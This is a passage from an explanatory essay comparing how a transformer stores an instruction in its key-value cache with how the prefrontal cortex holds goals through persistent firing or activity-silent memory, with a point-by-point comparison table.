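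The resemblance has a limit here too. Gershman and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people studied a series of word lists and then tried to recall the second-to-last one. Their recall depended on the length of that list but not on the length of the last one. If human recall worked like attention with fixed scores, a longer last list should have diluted the earlier one and made it harder to recall. People may first narrow their search to the right list. An attention head can also do this if its queries match the right passage closely enough.

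This theory concerns long-term memory, so it doesn't replace the classic account of how the prefrontal cortex maintains goals. Miller and Cohen likewise distinguish control by ongoing prefrontal activity from control through lasting connections, which they link to the hippocampus. The key-value cache may therefore correspond better to the hippocampus than to the prefrontal cortex.

### Comparing them point by point

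| | Persistent firing | Activity-silent memory | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the goal stored? | In the activity of neurons that excite one another | In temporary changes to synapses | In the instruction's cached keys and values, and partly in those of later tokens |
| Is it active between uses? | Yes | No, or too weakly to detect | No, the cache does nothing until a query reads it |
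| What triggers retrieval? | Nothing has to, because the goal is already active | An event such as the start of a trial | Each new token, if its query matches the stored keys |
| What protects it from distraction? | Feedback between neurons, and a gate that keeps out irrelevant input | Storage that doesn't depend on continuous firing | Later text can't change the stored vectors, but it can dilute or outweigh them |
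| Can it be cleared? | Yes, by stopping the activity or replacing it | It fades unless something refreshes it | Only by removing it from the cache, though the model can learn to ignore it |
| What does failure look like? | Habits return, or an old goal persists | The goal doesn't come back when needed | Recent text or habits from training take over |

The calcium that could support a silent memory in the brain lasts for seconds. If its effect had a time constant of 2 seconds, less than 1% would remain after 10 seconds, unless the neurons fired again and renewed it. A transformer's cache doesn't fade with time, and the instruction becomes harder to use only as more text is added. If a user left a conversation for a week, the model would continue as if no time had passed, provided the text and software were the same.

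Clearing a goal is harder for a transformer than for a brain. Li, Rosen and colleagues describe recordings in which bursts of prefrontal activity at about 20 to 35 cycles per second became more common when monkeys no longer needed a memory. The bursts may help clear the memory, but the evidence is only correlational. Brains don't always clear memories completely, since a location from one trial can bias a monkey's response on the next. But a transformer keeps both instructions in full if a user asks for French and later for German. At every token, it has to determine that the second replaces the first, much as Traylor and colleagues' model had to find the latest entry for a register.

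The two systems also differ in when they retrieve a goal. Watanabe and colleagues' monkeys recovered the target around the start of each trial, when they were about to use it. A transformer can read its instruction at every token, including thousands where the instruction makes no difference. The experiments in which a model thinks about one thing while copying another suggest that what it retrieves can still appear and disappear from token to token.

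### Similar storage, different maintenance

The comparison between transformers and the cortex is strongest if the cortex often stores goals silently. Both systems would then keep a goal in a form that has no effect by itself, retrieve it when the situation provides a suitable cue, and use it to favour one response over another. The instruction vectors that Bigoulaeva and colleagues called circuit selectors would do a similar job to Miller and Cohen's bias signals, by influencing which later components process the input. In both systems, an intact goal could still fail to guide behaviour because the system didn't retrieve it or because something else outweighed it.

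The argument that transformers and the prefrontal cortex differ in kind holds even if the brain can store goals silently, without sustained firing. In Watanabe and colleagues' experiment, once a monkey had recovered a target, prefrontal neurons could hold it in their activity until the monkey acted. A transformer has no loop that could sustain a goal's activity in this way, because only the text and the cache pass from one token to the next. Silent memory in the brain also depends on connections that change with use and fade, while a transformer stores an exact record that grows with the text and is never refreshed.

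If Mozumder and colleagues are right that the cortex maintains a goal mostly through firing, a transformer has no close counterpart to that process. It would be more like the person at the whiteboard, who has to reread the goal before adding each word. If the cortex relies mostly on silent storage, the resemblance is much closer, but only in how a goal is stored and found, not in how the cortex holds it once it is active.

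The cortex probably uses both firing and silent storage, on the evidence so far. Firing seems to dominate when an animal will need the memory within seconds, while silent or very weak storage seems to dominate when the animal has other things to do first. A transformer resembles the cortex mainly in the second case, which is also closer to following an instruction given thousands of tokens ago. Neither monkey study tested an instruction that applied continuously while the animal did something else, so we don't yet know which mechanism the brain would use for an instruction like "answer only in French".
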